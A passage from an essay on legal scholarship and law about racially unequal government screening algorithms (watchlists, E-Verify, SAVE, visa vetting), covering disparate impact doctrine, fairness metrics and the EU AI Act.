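Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, similarly argues that correcting a model in this way is not a racial classification and should not trigger strict scrutiny. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects more fundamentally to "purging" race from data. Courts and officials have long used birthplace, ancestry and religion to decide what race someone was, so race may not be separable from the other data. In 1923, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, was not white and could not become a citizen.

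Border vetting also poses a practical difficulty. Officials rarely learn whether someone they refused would have been dangerous, whereas courts eventually learn which defendants missed a hearing or committed a new offence. A vetting model therefore has little outcome data to learn from, however carefully it handles race. To correct for religion, the government would also have to record the religion of everyone it screened, which Muslim applicants might reasonably fear more than the original model.

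The law has also moved against race-conscious correction since Yang and Dobbie wrote. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to cover discriminatory results as well as intent. Five weeks later, according to Banks and colleagues, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time. They warn that retraining a model to narrow a racial gap could now count as discrimination. An agency might therefore face more legal risk for fixing an unequal system than for leaving it alone, though the Court has not settled whether such corrections are lawful.

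### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that, contrary to what scholars think, discrimination can be easier to challenge when an algorithm makes the decisions. A human manager may judge two identical applications differently before and after lunch. An algorithm applies the same criteria every time, and an investigator can run it again with one detail changed. It is also a single identifiable practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a class action covering about 1.5 million women failed largely because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge treated an AI hiring tool as a "unified policy" that a large group of applicants could challenge together.

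On this view, even an unexplainable model can be challenged, because a tester can feed in records and compare the results by race without knowing how the model works. Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information. Rejected applicants may not know an algorithm was involved, and they see only their own result. The proposed remedies are fictitious test applicants, mandatory reporting of outcomes by group, and a right for regulators to audit.

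A machine's decisions are easier to test than a person's, provided that the tester has access to the machine. Westat could measure E-Verify's errors because the government hired it to, and NIST can compare face recognition algorithms because developers submit them. A traveller has no access to a watchlist or a visa risk model. Sending in fake applicants is a recognised way to test landlords for discrimination, but making up a visa applicant could be a federal crime. The No Fly List also begins with people nominating names, so there may be no single algorithm to rerun.

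Lawsuits do not reliably reveal how these systems work either. When three Muslim men in California sued the FBI for allegedly using an informant to spy on them because of their faith, the government invoked the state secrets privilege. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a surveillance statute had not displaced that privilege. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues warn that discrimination could become harder to detect without proper safeguards. For a secret security system, that warning seems closer to the truth than Kim and Eisler's optimism, unless Congress gives an independent auditor access.

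Access would not settle every dispute. Huq describes the argument over COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could test the scores, but they disagreed about which kind of equality mattered.

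People wrongly placed on watchlists have sometimes done better by arguing that the government denied them fair procedure, which requires no proof of racial motive. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was stopped at San Francisco airport in 2005 because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly. A judge did not order the government to correct its records until 2014. Such cases can help an individual, but they do little about a pattern across a group. They also sometimes fail. In 2021 an appeals court rejected a challenge to the wider terrorist watchlist by 23 American citizens.

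### What statutes add

Congress can forbid more than the Constitution does. Under the usual disparate impact test, as explained in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a neutral system that harms a protected group is unlawful unless it serves an important interest and there is no less discriminatory way to design it. The test doesn't require proof of what the designers intended. For a citizenship check, one question would be whether the agency could update naturalisation records before flagging anyone.

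The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Court confirmed in 2015 that they also apply to housing. But these laws fit Hu's examples badly. Title VII governs employers, so it does not help a traveller refused a visa. Title VI bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, so it can apply to a state agency but not to the Department of Homeland Security's own border checks.

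Title VI is also hard for individuals to use. Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Justice Department's disparate impact regulations under Title VI. That left enforcement to federal agencies, which have since been abandoning it.

In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Banks and colleagues describe what followed. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact part of its Title VI rules, which had applied to bodies it funds, such as police departments. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the federal guidance on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. Three days later,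 the office concluded that the main federal law on fair lending does not allow disparate impact claims.

These opinions do not bind courts, and Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule them. Workers can still sue under Title VII. But Selmi's confidence that existing law could handle discriminatory algorithms rested mainly on disparate impact, which is a much weaker basis than it was in 2022.

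Election statutes have given voters some narrower protection. In October 2024, a federal judge halted Alabama's purge of supposed noncitizens because federal law forbids systematic removals within 90 days of a federal election. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Arizona ruled against a state law that told officials to check voters in SAVE if they had "reason to believe" the voters were not citizens. Federal law forbids applying different procedures to different voters, and naturalised citizens were the only eligible voters who faced the check, because SAVE then needed an immigration number to search for someone. That argument is much harder to make now that states can put every voter through SAVE, even if most of the voters wrongly flagged are still naturalised citizens.

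## How have scholars, advocates and Hu herself used the argument since 2017?

Some writers use "algorithmic Jim Crow" as a general name for racist outcomes from software. Others study, in their own terms, the problem Hu described, in which a government checks everyone and excludes some groups more than others. Hu's later work has moved towards policing and the rights of suspects.

### The phrase as a label

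Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, used the phrase "algorithmic Jim Crow" in its 2021 primer *Racism In, Racism Out*. In the primer, Chung lists it with "algorithmic redlining" and the "new Jim Code" as names for algorithmic discrimination, and approves of all three because they connect new technology with older racist policy.

The three terms describe different things. Redlining meant refusing mortgages and insurance in particular neighbourhoods, often Black ones, which federal housing officials had marked as bad risks in the 1930s. Algorithmic redlining does something similar with data, so it mainly concerns the price of private services and who can get them. Chung cites, for example, a 2017 investigation that found some car insurers charged up to 30% more in mostly minority areas than in whiter areas with similar accident costs.

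The sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined "the New Jim Code" in *Race After Technology* (2019) for technology that reproduces inequality while seeming more objective or progressive than what it replaced. She applies the term far beyond government, for example to a 2016 beauty contest in which software chose 44 winners, nearly all of them white.

Hu's term is narrower because it concerns official checks that people must pass to work, vote or travel. Chung's primer covers insurance, credit, schools, health care and policing, and excludes discrimination by religion, nationality and immigration status. Those traits are central to Hu's account of vetting, so the primer's evidence does little to confirm her predictions.

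Some of that evidence also favours algorithms. Chung cites a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than white ones, but discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders did. The algorithmic lenders did not discriminate at all in accepting or rejecting applications. Chung replies that being less discriminatory than the old system is not enough.

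### Work on the same problem

Scholars who cite Hu do not always engage much with her argument. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thanks Hu for conversation and suggestions, but lists "Big Data Blacklisting" in a footnote with eight other works on opaque systems. Because legislators have been reluctant to act, Katyal looks to private industry for codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Hu is concerned with people flagged by the government, and these measures offer them little, although a whistleblower at a contractor might reveal how a secret system works.

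Richardson and Kak (2022), in *Suspect Development Systems*, come closer to Hu's subject. They argue that lawmakers worried about AI overlook ordinary databases, which seem too simple to need regulating. In October 2020, police in Phoenix, Arizona, arrested a group protesting against police brutality. Officials then entered the protesters in the state's gang database, a step that required no predictive software. The entries listed them as members of "ACAB", a gang that did not exist and whose name police and prosecutors had taken from a protest chant.

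Being left out of a database can be as harmful. Richardson and Kak cite an estimate that between 23% and 33% of Ugandan adults had not received a national identity card. Officials can treat people without one as foreigners or security risks. E-Verify and SAVE carry the same two dangers.

In January 2022, researchers at New York University and Temple University's Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology (iLIT) sent evidence to the White House, which was considering an AI bill of rights. *iLIT & NYU Response to White House AI Bill of Rights Initiative* describes how the United Nations refugee agency collected biometrics in Kenya to distribute food during a famine. Many of the people it registered were Kenyan children. The government later denied them national identity cards because their biometrics were in a refugee database. This cut them off from jobs and health care. The biometric matches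 were correct in these cases, but the government wrongly treated people who had once needed food aid as foreigners.

Like Hu, the submission argues that equal protection law cannot deal with this kind of discrimination, but it states more clearly what is missing. Most other legal systems recognise "indirect discrimination", their name for disparate impact, as a general ground for a claim, while American law has no equivalent that covers every sector, including federal departments. The similarity to Hu's argument does not by itself show that Hu influenced either this submission or Richardson and Kak.

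### What equal error rates would fix

Researchers in algorithmic fairness often compare groups' false-positive rates. In a screening system, this rate is the share of harmless or eligible people the system flags. Equalising it makes the system as likely to flag such a person from one group as from another.

In the earlier invented example, the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 900,000 people in group A and 1% of the 100,000 in group B. If engineers brought group B's rate down to 0.1%, its wrongful flags would fall from 1,000 to 100. Better naturalisation records could produce this kind of improvement. But engineers could also equalise the rates by raising group A's to 1%, which would create 8,100 more wrongful flags and help nobody.

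Equal false-positive rates can also conflict with other kinds of equality. Suppose a system screens 10,000 northerners, of whom 100 are ineligible, and 10,000 southerners, of whom 200 are. In each group, it catches 80% of the ineligible people, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore wrongly flags 80 northerners and 160 southerners, so an eligible southerner is about twice as likely to be flagged as an eligible northerner. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that imperfect systems face this conflict whenever the true rates differ between groups. The dispute over COMPAS arose from the same conflict.

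Hu's argument suggests a deeper limit, because someone must first define what counts as an error. If ICE had defined contributing to society as earning a high salary, it could have excluded most applicants from poor countries and still made few mistakes by its own definition.

Error rates also don't measure how much a flag harms the person who receives it. In *More than the Sum of its Parts*, Lopez (2024) argues that algorithmic mistakes are especially unjust when people both depend heavily on a state body and belong to a disadvantaged group. Lopez's cases include German software that analyses the dialects of asylum seekers, who can hardly refuse to deal with the authority that uses it.

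Lopez builds on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that justice depends on how people treat one another, not on how they divide resources. Anderson wrote mainly about citizens, but Lopez extends a democratic state's obligations to noncitizens who come into contact with it. The extension would strengthen Hu's case at the border, where the Jim Crow analogy is weak, but it will persuade only people who think a state owes foreigners much the same justification it owes citizens. American immigration law largely rests on the opposite assumption.

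Lopez gives accuracy some weight, because a system that works well and offers effective remedies may be acceptable even when people depend on it. Reducing false flags is therefore worthwhile, even though it does not change how danger is defined or how much harm a mistake causes.

### How Hu's own work changed

In *Biometrics and an AI Bill of Rights*, Hu (2022) still writes about border security and immigration enforcement, but alongside policing and warfare. She now sees the main danger as the threat to criminal procedure rights, which protect people when the state investigates or prosecutes them. She also moves from saying that equality law must evolve to calling for an AI bill of rights. The White House published a nonbinding "blueprint" for one in October 2022.

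By the time Hu testified at a Senate hearing in November 2023, her subject had widened to AI in general. William & Mary, her university, reports her central line as "either the law governs AI or AI governs the law". As in 2017, she worried that apparently neutral systems could reproduce "existing hierarchies", but she now also asked whether private technology companies should stand between citizens and their constitutional rights. Her op-ed on the same theme, *Either the law will govern AI, or AI will govern the law* (2023), appeared in The Hill that week and mentions neither Jim Crow nor identity screening.

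The slogan is less useful than the 2017 argument. Hu warned that courts might uphold discriminatory screening, in which case the law would govern the system without protecting the people the system excluded. The op-ed partly acknowledges this by noting that power can bend the law, but it does not say which laws should change.

"Critical Data Theory" is more ambitious and draws on Critical Race Theory, a movement in legal scholarship which holds that law helped create racial categories and the hierarchies built on them. Hu argues that law and technology now create categories of suspect data in a similar way, but leaves open whether Critical Race Theory is the best model. The article cites "Algorithmic Jim Crow" on the use of AI to distribute benefits, track identities and control access to rights. Hu presented an earlier version of the theory to researchers outside law in a keynote at a 2021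 conference on computational social science. Sarah Shugars, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, discussed that talk in *Critical computational social science* (2024).

The article's main example is now mass incarceration rather than the border. Hu suggests that AI may make mass incarceration worse and harder to challenge, but does not show that AI caused it. By the figures Hu cites, imprisonment began growing in 1972, decades before police and courts had these tools. Hu also discusses privacy more than in 2017, and treats judges' references to George Orwell's *1984* as a sign that courts are struggling to apply existing doctrine to mass surveillance. In 2013, for instance, a federal judge called the government's bulk collection of telephone records "almost-Orwellian".

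In *Facial Recognition AI*, Hu (2025) discusses police surveillance in New York. After a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, police could draw on a network of up to 18,000 cameras. Face recognition failed to identify the suspect, Luigi Mangione, who had worn a hood and mask, but a customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognised him. Hu concludes that cities are asking residents to give up their anonymity for a technology whose benefits remain largely unproven.

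One failed search is weak evidence about how well the technology works. Hu also reports that New York police ran more than 5,100 searches with Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of images from the internet, and that many officers said it had helped them make arrests. Cameras also helped in the Thompson case, where an image from a hostel led to the tip after police released it.

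The 2017 and 2025 articles both concern systems that collect data on everyone to find a few suspects. In 2017 Hu feared mainly that a system would wrongly exclude people, but in the 2025 article a correct identification can also be a harm, because it ends a person's anonymity. This makes the argument broader and less dependent on unequal error rates, but it also makes discrimination less central. "Facial Recognition AI" cites "Algorithmic Jim Crow" in a footnote about data analysis, alongside works on algorithmic bias.

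### Rules for screening systems in late 2026

In a 2025 article, Hu recommends the European Union's approach as a point of comparison. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices outright, including building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. It also bans using biometrics to infer a person's race or religion, with some exceptions for police.

The Act treats many border systems as "high-risk", including software that assesses whether a traveller poses a security risk and software that helps officials decide visa or asylum applications. Developers will have to examine their data for bias and design their systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. The original Act gave the EU's largest border and migration databases until the end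 of 2030.

European law also shows how hard it is to write a rule against proxies. ETIAS is an EU scheme for screening visitors who do not need a visa. The 2018 law that created it forbids risk indicators based on race, religion or ethnic origin, but allows indicators that combine nationality, city of residence, education and occupation. Such a combination could still single out members of an ethnic or religious group.

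The White House budget office issued guidance on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. It requires testing and an impact assessment when a system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights. Agencies must also offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. But the guidance dropped the Biden administration's instruction to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. An agency might also avoid the requirements by arguing that the system's flag is only a lead and that an officer makes the decision.

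The guidance does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not apply to much of the matching in E-Verify and SAVE.
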